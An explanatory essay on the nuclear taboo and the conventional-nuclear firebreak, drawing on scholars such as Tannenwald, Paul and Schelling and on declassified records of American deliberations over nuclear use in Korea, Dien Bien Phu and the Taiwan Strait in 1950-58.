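# The nuclear taboo and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons

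## What are the nuclear taboo and the firebreak?

The nuclear taboo is a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong or unthinkable. The firebreak is the recognised gap between nuclear war and conventional war, which armies fight with ordinary explosives. Both terms appear in attempts to explain why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later. "Use" here means dropping or launching a weapon for any purpose other than testing, the definition the political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). In a looser sense, governments have used nuclear weapons throughout this period to threaten rivals and reassure allies.

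Few people expected this record. Armies seldom give up a weapon that has worked once. In 1960, the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years. Tannenwald recounts that by the 1980s the world had nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons, and militaries had detailed plans for using them.

### The weapons and the states that have them

Yield is the energy an explosion releases, given as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million. The Nagasaki bomb yielded about 20 kilotons. The first American hydrogen device, tested in November 1952, yielded 10.4 megatons, more than 500 times as much (Watts 2013, *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo*). Designers have since developed weapons with lower yields too. The American B61-12 bomb has a yield of between 0.3 and 50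 kilotons (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

Strategic nuclear weapons are meant for striking an enemy's homeland from afar, while tactical or "non-strategic" weapons are meant for use on the battlefield or in the theatre of war. The distinction is based on purpose and corresponds only loosely to yield. A B61-12 bomb carried by a fighter aircraft counts as non-strategic, although its highest yield is two and a half times that of the Nagasaki bomb. The W76-2, an 8-kiloton warhead carried on a long-range submarine missile, counts as strategic.

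Deterrence means dissuading an attack by threatening retaliation. It depends mainly on the defender being able to strike back after being attacked, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for the research corporation RAND. Even a large arsenal deters poorly if one surprise raid could destroy it. First use means using a nuclear weapon before the opponent does, and a pledge of no first use still allows nuclear retaliation. China has long made such a pledge and repeated it in November 2025.

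Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda put the world total in January 2026 at 12,187 warheads, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. All the figures are estimates, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

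| State | First test | Military stockpile | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | not known | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 60 |

The world's total number of nuclear warheads has fallen since the end of the Cold War because Russia and the United States have been dismantling old ones. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expects the total to start rising in the coming years as dismantlement slows and new deployments speed up (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

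### Behaviour, tradition and taboo

Non-use alone does not show why leaders hold back. They may fear retaliation, have too few bombs, lack a suitable target, or find the idea revolting. Tannenwald allows that luck played a part. The great powers also fought no conventional wars against each other during the Cold War, so some of the record may reflect a reluctance to fight at all. The political scientist John Mueller even called nuclear weapons irrelevant to the long peace.

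The economist Thomas Schelling popularised the phrase "tradition of non-use" in the 1960s. He meant an expectation of restraint that all sides recognise, and that holds even when using a nuclear weapon would bring a tactical advantage. T. V. Paul gives the fullest treatment in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), and describes the practice as an "accustomed obligation". In Paul's account, the horrifying physical effects of the weapons and the damage that using them would do to a state's reputation shaped the practice. Each decision to abstain then became a reason for the next one. Paul also thinks the tradition is partly an invention of convenience, since a reputation for restraint helped the United States and the Soviet Union justify keeping the bomb while denying it to others.

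The standard definition of the nuclear taboo, from Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), is a de facto prohibition against the first use of nuclear weapons. She defines the taboo as the belief that first use is wrong, rather than the fact that the weapons go unused. A norm is a standard of right and wrong, and a taboo is an especially forceful norm that guards against danger. Tannenwald finds several features of a taboo in the nuclear case. There is a prohibition, it concerns something dangerous, people expect awful or incalculable consequences from breaking it, and a single small nuclear explosion would cross its bright line.

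Tannenwald concedes that the nuclear taboo differs in other respects from the taboos anthropologists study. A Hindu who observes the taboo on beef does not keep beef or prepare to eat it. Nuclear-armed states, however, own nuclear weapons and openly prepare to use them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five of them do so pending disarmament. When Tannenwald wrote, no treaty had outlawed the use of nuclear weapons. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the World Court found their use generally unlawful but could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans possession, use and threats of use. It has 75 parties, according to nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026), a copy of a UN News story. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty does not bind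 them.

For Tannenwald, the prohibition is still a taboo because people treat it as one. Leaders who believe a taboo exists will take it into account, whether or not an anthropologist would use the word. In October 1953, only eight years after Nagasaki, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to "remove the taboo" from atomic weapons. There had been little time for a tradition to develop, but he already felt obliged to fight the belief.

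The taboo is more than a record of non-use. Realists, who explain international politics by power and interest, doubt that anyone can tell a taboo apart from ordinary prudence. They would be right if the only evidence were that nuclear weapons had not been used. Tannenwald therefore looks at how officials argued in private, at votes and treaties, and at changes in military policy such as the removal of nuclear weapons from the US army and marines.

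### The firebreak

A firebreak is a strip of land cleared so that a fire on one side cannot reach the other. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, the strategist Bernard Brodie (1965) traced the word's military sense to Alain Enthoven, an economist in the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, defence secretary to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Enthoven's use was the earliest Brodie knew of, and a speech Enthoven gave in Los Angeles on 10 February 1963 drew particular attention to the theory. Brodie had already expressed the idea in 1959, when he wrote of a "vast watershed of difference" between using and not using nuclear weapons.

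Enthoven recalled in an interview with WGBH that American strategy in the 1950s rested on the perception that the United States was overwhelmingly superior in nuclear weapons and the Soviet bloc in conventional forces. If the Soviet bloc did have that advantage, the West would have to use nuclear weapons early in any large war, and a firebreak would be of little use to it. Enthoven and other advocates of the firebreak therefore wanted bigger conventional armies, so that NATO could fight hard without being forced by weakness to use nuclear weapons.

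Brodie thought almost everyone had to accept that the world saw a difference in kind between nuclear and other weapons, but he doubted that Washington should reinforce that difference. A firebreak works only if the enemy also believes in it, and an enemy who does may be less afraid of conventional fighting. Brodie pointed to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union backed down quickly, in his view because its leaders thought any fighting with the United States extremely dangerous. Had they trusted in a firebreak, they might have pressed further. The objection has force, and it applies only to the firebreak, which could encourage countries to start fighting by making the fighting less likely to turn nuclear.

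Later writers describe the firebreak as wide or narrow. Watts, an analyst at a Washington defence think tank, calls a firebreak "wide" or "robust" when a country's leaders are quite reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and narrow when they are less reluctant. He treats a wide firebreak as equivalent to a strong taboo and a high nuclear threshold. The threshold is the point in a conflict at which a state would use nuclear weapons. In 2013 he judged that firebreaks were narrowing in Russia, Pakistan, India, Iran and possibly China, and that nuclear use within ten or twenty years was becoming more likely.

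The usage is convenient, but it blurs the difference between a firebreak and a taboo. Leaders can be extremely reluctant to use nuclear weapons out of fear alone, which makes the firebreak wide even without a taboo. Watts also assigns a firebreak to each country, but one country's wide firebreak gives little protection if its opponent's is narrow. The gap that Brodie discussed lay between two opponents and depended on both of them seeing it.

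### Three hard cases

A government that sees nothing wrong with nuclear weapons and abstains only because its enemy would retaliate has no taboo. It still helps to sustain the tradition of non-use in the broad sense, because each year it adds to the record and its neighbours may come to expect restraint from it. Paul would hesitate to give it credit even for that, because he attributes non-use between nuclear powers largely to mutual deterrence. On his account, the informal norm is visible in wars against opponents who could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. In such a war, this government would behave differently from one that thought nuclear use wrong.

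The United States and Russia have planned and trained for nuclear use for decades while abstaining from it. The two main authorities, Paul and Tannenwald, disagree about whether to call this restraint a taboo. Paul defines a taboo strictly, as a ban that people obey without reasoning or even talking about it, like the bans on incest and cannibalism. He prefers "tradition" because officers who write target lists reason about nuclear use as part of their job. Tannenwald grants that the plans exist but keeps "taboo" because the prohibition covers use, not preparation. They disagree partly about the word and partly about whether leaders who could gain from a nuclear strike weigh it like any other option or dismiss it. Neither the target lists nor the record of non-use can settle that factual question.

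Lauren Sukin of the London School of Economics argues in World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* that a taboo on use does not cover threats, which are better understood as signals. This is correct by the taboo's definition. Yet when President Putin raised the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces in February 2022, the UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to deplore the step, and Russian officials were soon denying any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, as Podvig (2026) recounts in *The limits of nuclear threats*. Governments evidently disapprove of some nuclear threats as well, even though the taboo strictly covers only use.

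A state that answers a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons does not break the taboo, which concerns first use. The attacker has already ended the record of non-use. A pledge of no first use would also permit the reply. Deterrence depends on this exception, because a threat to retaliate is not credible if everyone believes the victim would consider retaliation unthinkable. Parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons have accepted a stricter rule, under which a nuclear reply is as unlawful as the attack.

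A war that has turned nuclear has already crossed the firebreak between conventional and nuclear weapons, but other firebreaks may remain. The strategist Herman Kahn, whom Watts cites, thought that enemies in a nuclear war could still choose to spare each other's cities or homelands. Brodie added that people who fear and abhor a weapon are less likely to fire it automatically, even in response to an enemy's use of it.

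### Why the distinctions matter under pressure

Fear, habit and moral belief all produce the same behaviour as long as nobody is tempted to use nuclear weapons, but their effects differ when circumstances change. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) illustrates this with precision nuclear weapons, which combine a low yield with accurate guidance. A nuclear-armed state might, for example, be losing a war to an opponent that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally, and be able to destroy an armoured column in an empty desert with one such weapon.

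If only fear of retaliation had restrained the state, little would restrain it now except worry about the precedent for later wars. A moral objection to killing civilians would not restrain it much either, because few civilians would die. For that reason, Goddard and Larkin distinguish this objection, which they call noncombatant immunity, from the taboo. The taboo applies to nuclear weapons of any size, so a leader who held it would refuse to use one. Whether Paul's tradition would restrain the state is less certain, because that depends on how much a government close to defeat still cares about its reputation.

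Goddard and Larkin divide the fear of nuclear war into two parts, how destructive the war would be and how credible the threat to wage it is. Smaller weapons weaken restraint if states hold back because they fear enormous destruction. But they may strengthen it if states hold back because they believe the other side would fire, since a threat to use a modest weapon is easier to believe than a threat to start a war that would destroy both sides.

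They add that people also use norms to make arguments. A government might defend a small, accurate warhead as the humane choice, using concern for civilians to justify nuclear use. Whether the argument succeeded would depend on who opposed it and how well, and nobody could predict that by measuring the norm's strength in peacetime.

A breach would also affect the notions differently. One nuclear attack would permanently end the record of non-use. But the belief that nuclear weapons should not be used could survive, as the taboo on cannibalism survives occasional violations, provided that other states treated the attack as a horror and the attacker as an outcast. Watts feared that onlookers would instead judge the attack to have worked.

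## Why did the United States not use nuclear weapons in Korea, at Dien Bien Phu or over Taiwan?

Between 1950 and 1958, American leaders discussed using nuclear weapons in the Korean War, at the French base of Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, and in two confrontations with China over islands in the Taiwan Strait, but no president ordered their use. None of the opponents had nuclear weapons, although all had the backing of the Soviet Union, which did. The State Department has since published diplomatic records containing many of the reasons officials gave each other in private. The records on Korea are the fullest.

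### Truman and Korea, 1950–51

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By August the American-led United Nations force held only a small area around the port of Pusan. PBS recounts that Washington decided on 1 August to send ten B-29 bombers carrying unarmed atomic bombs to the Pacific island of Guam. One bomber crashed on take-off near San Francisco, killing a dozen people and scattering mildly radioactive uranium around the airfield. The others reached Guam and stood by. In September the landing at Inchon rescued the force at Pusan, so nobody had to decide whether to use the bombs. In *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) did not recall the government or the public worrying much at that time that using the bomb would prevent a tradition of non-use.

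In late November a large Chinese army drove the UN force back. At a press conference on 30 November, a reporter asked President Truman whether his response might include the atomic bomb. Truman said it included every weapon the United States had, and that there had always been "active consideration" of the bomb's use. He added that it was a terrible weapon that should not be used on innocent men, women and children. He also said that the commander in the field would have charge of the weapons. The transcript published by the Truman Library (1950) includes a White House correction from the same day, which said that only the president could authorise the bomb's use and that he had not done so.

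The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, arrived in Washington four days later. Truman's advisers expected Attlee to ask for consultation, and probably a veto, and they recommended promising nothing that would restrict the United States. But on 7 December Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked for this in writing, and Truman refused, saying that writing down a man's word did not make it any better.

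*Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup and Arneson, 1950) describes how officials then took the promise back. A 1943 agreement at Quebec had required British consent to any use of the bomb. Members of Congress had objected strongly, and American negotiators had ended the arrangement in January 1948. Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, therefore drafted something weaker. In the final communiqué, which the Truman Library also publishes, Truman said only that he hoped the bomb would never be needed and that it was his "desire" to keep Attlee informed. The Americans asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own files.

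Attlee made clear how much a nuclear attack would damage the alliance, but he did not obtain a veto. Truman had not authorised an attack, so there was none for Attlee to stop. British governments kept asking for a formal right to be consulted until at least 1954, while Washington insisted on deciding alone (Jones 2011, *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*).

Preparations for using nuclear weapons went furthest in April 1951, when American officials feared that Soviet or Chinese aircraft based outside Korea were about to attack the UN force. Truman transferred nine complete atomic bombs to the Air Force for dispatch to the western Pacific, days before he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander. The bombs were meant mainly for retaliation if the enemy widened the war. The attack never came, and the bombers sent to the Pacific returned home that summer.

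Public opinion did not stop Truman from using nuclear weapons in Korea. *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*, an article in Small Wars Journal, notes that a majority of Americans favoured using the bomb there in November 1951, and argues that the tradition of non-use was far from inevitable.

### Eisenhower and the stalemate in Korea, 1953

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the front had barely moved for well over a year and the armistice talks had broken down. He raised the use of atomic weapons himself at a meeting of the National Security Council (1953) on 11 February. The two sides had agreed to leave an area of about 28 square miles around the town of Kaesong alone so that talks could take place. General Mark Clark, the American commander, reported that the area was now full of Chinese and North Korean troops and supplies. Eisenhower thought it was a good target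 for tactical atomic weapons. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unwise to mention this to the allies yet. Eisenhower replied that allies who objected could be asked for three or more extra divisions instead, but he ended by ruling out any discussion of weapons with them.

The military's own doubts were mostly about targets. In late March, General J. Lawton Collins, the army's chief of staff, told diplomats that he was very sceptical about using atomic weapons on the battlefield in Korea. The enemy had dug in along a 150-mile front, and a test the week before had shown that well dug-in men could survive close to an explosion. The UN force was more exposed because it depended on the ports of Pusan and Inchon. Either port would make an ideal target for a Soviet bomb, as would any fleet landing troops. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of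 Discussion* also records Paul Nitze, the department's head of policy planning, saying that there was no "unshakeable policy barrier" to using the bomb. He wanted to know whether it would work, because a failure would make the rest of the stockpile look less formidable, and whether it would be worth the trouble with allies and the risk of Soviet nuclear retaliation.

Eisenhower kept returning to the idea. On 31 March he told the National Security Council that there were not many good tactical targets, but that using the bomb would be worthwhile if it brought a substantial victory and an advance to the narrow "waist" of Korea. A civilian consultant at the meeting wanted to use "a couple" of bombs. Eisenhower answered that perhaps they should, but that the effect on the allies would be very serious, because they expected to be the battleground in any atomic war between the United States and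 the Soviet Union.

On 6 May Eisenhower suggested trying an atomic bomb on North Korean airfields, and told the National Security Council that it had to be considered "simply another weapon in our arsenal". Bradley doubted that the airfields were suitable. A week later Eisenhower wondered whether using atomic weapons against dugouts might be cheaper than shipping conventional ammunition across the Pacific. General John Hull, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, told the council that Korea itself had no good strategic targets. He expected the weapons to be highly advantageous if the war extended beyond Korea, provided the United States used them in considerable numbers.

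The later plan was much larger than the attack on Kaesong that Eisenhower had first suggested. In May the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that, if the talks failed and the government wanted to settle the war by force, the United States should attack China and Manchuria by air and sea and advance to the waist of Korea, with "extensive strategical and tactical use of atomic bombs". They warned that this might lead to a long war with China, war with the Soviet Union or even a global war, and that the United States might lose allies. Walter Bedell Smith, the under secretary of state, thought that NATO might temporarily break up, but he also thought a quick victory would win many allies back.

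On 20 May the National Security Council agreed to adopt this plan as a "general guide" if more forceful action became necessary. Eisenhower worried greatly that Soviet aircraft would attack Japan's almost undefended cities, and much less about Chinese intervention. The discussion assumed an operation in about May 1954, and the Council put off further consideration until other studies were complete. The two sides signed an armistice on 27 July 1953, so the condition never arose.

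Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later credited their atomic threats with ending the war. Historians disagree. Stalin had died in March, and his successors had their own reasons to want a settlement. Schelling thought the threat's influence was unclear. The May meetings are good evidence that Eisenhower was willing to plan for nuclear war, but they don't show why the Chinese signed the armistice.

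### Dulles and the "false distinction"

At the February meeting, Dulles complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and said that the United States should try to break down this "false distinction". According to the State Department's *Use of United Kingdom Bases and Consultation with the United Kingdom* (1953), he later told Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, that it was wrong to attach "the stigma of immorality" to any particular weapon. Eisenhower agreed that the taboo had to go. But Dulles admitted in March that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given the state of world opinion at the time.

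The question became more urgent because the new administration wanted a defence that the country could afford for decades, and nuclear weapons seemed able to replace some of the expensive conventional forces. At the National Security Council meeting of 7 October 1953, much of which was spent arguing over the budget, Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, asked whether the government intended to use the weapons on which it was spending so much. Eisenhower told the Joint Chiefs to count on them in a general war but not to plan on using them in "minor affairs". He did not want to announce anything, because he thought nothing would upset the world so much.

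The National Security Council paper he approved on 30 October, NSC 162/2, went further than that instruction. NSC 162/2 stated in paragraph 39b that in the event of hostilities the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions". It told officials to obtain advance consent from allies whose bases the United States would need. The Council also kept the policy secret, which was odd if nuclear weapons were to be treated as ordinary.

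The State and Defense Departments soon disagreed about what paragraph 39b meant. Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, gave the State Department's reading, which was that the paragraph allowed the military to plan on having nuclear weapons available and supported moving most of them into military custody. It did not commit the president to using them in every war. In a limited war he would still have to consider whether using them would widen the fighting, drive away allies or make an enemy nuclear attack more likely. On this reading nuclear weapons were still very different from other munitions, because a president does not weigh such questions before allowing artillery to fire.

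Dulles and Eisenhower tried to persuade the British and French at a conference in Bermuda in December. Eisenhower told Winston Churchill, by then prime minister again, that if the communists deliberately broke the Korean armistice, the United States would expect to use atomic weapons against military targets but not to bomb cities. Churchill "quite accepted this", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1953). He soon had second thoughts. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's account of the talks, he worried that using the weapons in Korea might start a wider war and lead to the destruction of London. Churchill and Eden warned that the United States might do something "morally repellant to most of the world", Dulles wrote in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1953). They preferred to wait after an attack for public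 opinion to develop, which they thought would probably happen quickly.

Back in Washington, Dulles told the National Security Council that both allies had shown "very stubborn resistance" to any automatic use of atomic weapons. Eisenhower added that in their last conversation Churchill had seemed more concerned with preventing an announcement than with preventing the use itself. So Churchill objected partly because he worried about British safety and partly because he worried about appearances, since he expected other people to find the bombing revolting. That expectation made American policy harder to carry out.

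The campaign continued for years. At a closed NATO meeting in 1954, American officials said that nuclear weapons had in fact become conventional. Tannenwald recounts that Admiral Arthur Radford, Bradley's successor as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. That year's policy paper, *NSC 5602/1 Basic National Security Policy*, which The President and the Bomb reproduces in part, called for integrating nuclear weapons with the rest of the arsenal, but their use in wars short of general war still depended on the president's authorisation. Schelling considered the 1953 policy more rhetorical than factual. That seems right about presidential decisions, but less so about the armed forces, which planned and bought weapons based on it.

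### Dien Bien Phu, 1954

In NSC 162/2, the administration had named Indochina and Taiwan as so important that an attack on them would probably compel the United States to respond with military force. The new policy was tested in March 1954, when the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement fighting French rule in Vietnam, besieged a large French garrison at Dien Bien Phu.

Radford favoured an American air strike to relieve Dien Bien Phu, and the main plan, Operation Vulture, relied on conventional bombs. A Pentagon study group concluded that three tactical atomic weapons, properly used, could destroy the besieging force, and Radford had the idea put to the State Department in April. Schelling cites the historian McGeorge Bundy's suggestion that Dulles and Radford also saw a chance, beyond Indochina, to make atomic bombs internationally acceptable.

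Eisenhower did not intervene at Dien Bien Phu, so he never had to choose between atomic and conventional bombs. He and congressional leaders wanted allies to take part, but Britain refused, and the garrison fell on 7 May. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, had opposed intervention throughout because he believed that bombing would not be enough and that ground troops would have to follow.

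The French foreign minister, Georges Bidault, later said that Dulles had privately offered him two atomic bombs in April. He said he declined because bombs dropped near the base would have harmed the garrison as well as the besiegers. Dulles denied making the offer, and no American record of it has been found. Some historians think Bidault misunderstood a general remark about nuclear weapons, while others think Dulles may have been sounding him out. Even if Bidault's account is accurate, Dulles had no authority to hand over the bombs, so the story is better evidence of Dulles's attitude than of how close the United States came to using them.

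In a well-known explanation for Eisenhower's restraint, his biographer Stephen Ambrose wrote that he angrily refused to use "those awful things" against Asians a second time in less than ten years. This account would be strong evidence of moral unease and concern for Asian opinion, but it comes from an interview that Ambrose said he held long afterwards, and other researchers have since questioned whether many of Ambrose's interviews with Eisenhower took place.

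### The Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 and 1958

After losing the Chinese civil war, the Nationalist government had retreated to Taiwan, but it still held Quemoy, Matsu and other small islands close to the mainland. Communist China began shelling Quemoy in September 1954. Radford and most of the other chiefs wanted to help defend the islands, by bombing the mainland if necessary, but Ridgway dissented. In early March 1955 Dulles told Eisenhower that defending the islands would require atomic weapons, and Eisenhower agreed.

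Both men then said much the same in public. At a press conference that month, Eisenhower said he saw no reason why such weapons should not be used on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Bundy judged this to be more exhortation than decision, and Schelling agreed. Eisenhower's private exchange with Dulles suggests that the remark was at least partly a warning to China. In April the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, offered to negotiate, and the crisis subsided.

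Schelling thought Dulles might have seen Quemoy as a superb opportunity to use nuclear weapons. The United States would have used short-range weapons, purely in defence, against invading troops at sea or on beaches without civilians. Eisenhower might have authorised this, and the European allies might have approved. China did not invade, so the opportunity did not arise.

China resumed shelling the islands on a larger scale on 23 August 1958. Morton Halperin's classified 1966 study for RAND describes the American response, and Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, later publicised the passages that censors had removed. The Joint Chiefs assumed that if China made a determined attack on the islands, the United States would have to use nuclear weapons against mainland airfields. General Nathan Twining, their chairman, accepted that the Soviet Union would almost certainly retaliate with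 nuclear weapons against Taiwan and possibly against Okinawa, where the United States had bases. Air Force commanders in the Pacific wanted permission to use nuclear weapons from the start because they had made few plans for fighting without them.

Eisenhower refused and ordered commanders to plan on using conventional weapons first. He kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself. The United States sent artillery that could fire nuclear shells, which Schelling took to be a deliberate threat, but relied on escorting Nationalist supply ships and arming Nationalist aircraft with new conventional missiles. These measures kept Quemoy supplied, and in October China announced a ceasefire.

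### Which reasons the records support

A shortage of bombs does little to explain why the United States did not use them after 1950. In 1950 it had about 300, and its commanders wanted to save them for a possible war with the Soviet Union. By 1953 it had more than 1,000, and the Joint Chiefs were proposing to use them in large numbers.

A lack of good targets is the best-documented reason for not using the bomb inside Korea. It does not explain why the United States did not bomb Manchuria or the rest of China, where the generals expected atomic weapons to be effective. Fear of the Soviet Union entering the war and of losing allies mattered more there. Eisenhower raised both concerns in a secret meeting with his own advisers, where he had no evident motive to invent them. Both appear again in the 1958 Taiwan crisis, when the Soviet Union could retaliate far more heavily. At Dien Bien Phu the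 allies' refusal was decisive, but because they refused to join the war at all, it is weak evidence about nuclear weapons in particular.

Moral unease is harder to trace. Truman expressed it in public. In the National Security Council records of 1953, Eisenhower and Dulles treat it mainly as a belief held by other people, which they hoped to change. Tannenwald cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who argues that moral considerations help to explain American non-use in the first ten years of the Cold War. Realists can answer that the risk of losing NATO or starting a war with the Soviet Union would have deterred any prudent president. Eisenhower's stated motives in the records support the realists, but some of the harm he expected from using the weapons came from revulsion abroad, which even a president without scruples would have had to consider.

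None of these crises forced Eisenhower to choose between using nuclear weapons and accepting a defeat he considered intolerable. Schelling pointed out that Dulles stood to lose if such a choice arose over Taiwan, because threatening to use nuclear weapons and then letting China conquer the island without using them would have "engraved the taboo in granite".

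## How did a record of non-use become a prohibition?

In 1945 the atomic bomb carried little stigma. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of its use on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Most American leaders saw the two attacks as a continuation of the bombing of cities, which had already killed 80,000 to 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single raid. Tannenwald finds early protest only among pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists. By 1994 approval of the bombings had fallen to just over half.

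Nina Tannenwald traces the change to four pathways: pressure from societies, states' efforts to stigmatise a rival's weapons, the choices of individual leaders, and repeated non-use. In her view, it took the combination to produce a taboo. The American government resisted the taboo for most of the 1950s, so it was not simply a rule that the strongest state made to suit itself.

### Pressure from societies

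By publicising what nuclear weapons do and persuading people that using them would be wrong, campaigners can make their use more politically damaging for a leader. The prospect of that damage can deter even a leader who doesn't share the campaigners' moral objection.

In 1950 the World Peace Council, a communist-led body, launched the Stockholm appeal for a ban on nuclear weapons, and 500 million people signed it. The figure overstates independent support, because many signatures came from communist countries whose governments backed the campaign. The appeal had little visible effect in the United States, where a majority favoured using the bomb in Korea the following year.

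Radioactive fallout did more to change minds, because it gave people who lived far from any likely battlefield a personal reason to object. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had expected, and radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. A Japanese petition against the bomb collected about 30 million signatures. Scientists had already found strontium-90, a component of fallout that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products.

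A protest movement spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan. Its members marched, bought newspaper advertisements and sailed into testing zones, and the physician Albert Schweitzer broadcast appeals against testing. Tannenwald thinks the movement's main achievement was to change how people saw the bomb, from a very large explosive to something closer to a poison. In the mid-1950s, polls began to show that most Americans favoured no first use.

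The movement's effect on leaders is unusually well documented because they complained about it. Dulles told the National Security Council in May 1957 that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war, the world would see it as a ruthless military power, as it had once seen Germany. In August 1958 Eisenhower told advisers enthusiastic about the latest tests that the new weapons were tremendously powerful, but less powerful than world opinion. That year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing. Their 1963 agreement to stop testing in the atmosphere was the first to ban the testing of a weapon.

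The protesters had campaigned mostly against tests, however, and the 1963 treaty let governments continue them underground. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear tests, but it has not come into force because it lacks ratification by several states, including the United States, Russia and China. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

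### Stigma as a weapon against a rival

A state may attack the legitimacy of a weapon because its rival depends on that weapon more. In June 1946 the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed a convention that would outlaw making, storing and using atomic weapons and would require states to destroy their stocks within three months. Only the United States had any at the time, though the Soviet Union was working on its own bomb. The Soviet Union kept proposing a ban on use through the 1950s. It had larger conventional forces than NATO, so a ban would have weakened it less.

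Most Western governments rejected any ban on use that came without verified disarmament. But both superpowers wanted to look reasonable, so they kept attending disarmament talks, however cynically, and the talks kept the bomb's legitimacy in question. Tannenwald calls this "rhetorical entrapment". China's leaders supported the Stockholm appeal because they hoped it would discourage the United States from using nuclear weapons in Korea.

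Tannenwald argues that Soviet propaganda helped establish the taboo only because Western protesters and developing countries wanted much the same thing. This counters the sceptical view that the taboo was simply successful Soviet propaganda. The timing supports her. The US government first responded to the Soviet campaign by defending nuclear weapons more energetically, and it yielded only when its own public and its allies objected too.

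Much of this argument took place at the United Nations, which also changed how governments classified the bomb. In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution called for the elimination of atomic weapons and of other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime scientific research, had drafted that wording two months earlier for a joint statement with Britain and Canada. He later wrote that he had been thinking mainly of biological weapons. In August 1948 the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments formally defined "weapons of mass destruction" as atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect.

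The commission needed the definition to settle which weapons lay outside its remit, but the category stayed in use after it had served that purpose. It included every atomic weapon, however small the explosion, but not a fleet of bombers carrying incendiaries. When Dulles argued in 1957 that new tactical weapons need not cause vast destruction, he was in effect trying, without success, to persuade people to take those weapons out of the category.

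### The choices of leaders

On 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Truman read reports of its effects, saw photographs and ordered a halt to further atomic attacks. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. After the war he refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, which stayed with a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. He said that the bomb was "not for military uses" and that the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Meanwhile, the Air Force was planning to drop atomic bombs on enemy cities, much as it had in Japan.

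Truman also began a huge nuclear build-up, so his legacy is mixed. Tannenwald suggests that if Eisenhower had been president first, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible because Eisenhower wanted in 1953 to treat the bomb like any other weapon.

In the 1960s the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, let it be known that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first, even though NATO's official strategy depended on the threat to do so. Rusk later wrote that after such an attack Americans would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations. Unlike Dulles, he agreed with the judgement he was describing.

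### Repetition

Leaders may at first abstain from using nuclear weapons for any reason, including a shortage of bombs. After several crises, others expect them to abstain, and eventually a leader who wants to use the weapons has to justify it. Customary international law grows in a similar way, when states follow a practice for long enough and come to believe that they must. After the Korean War, the new US Joint Chiefs were already worried about the precedent that non-use had set, and they asked for a clearer decision on whether they could count on nuclear weapons.

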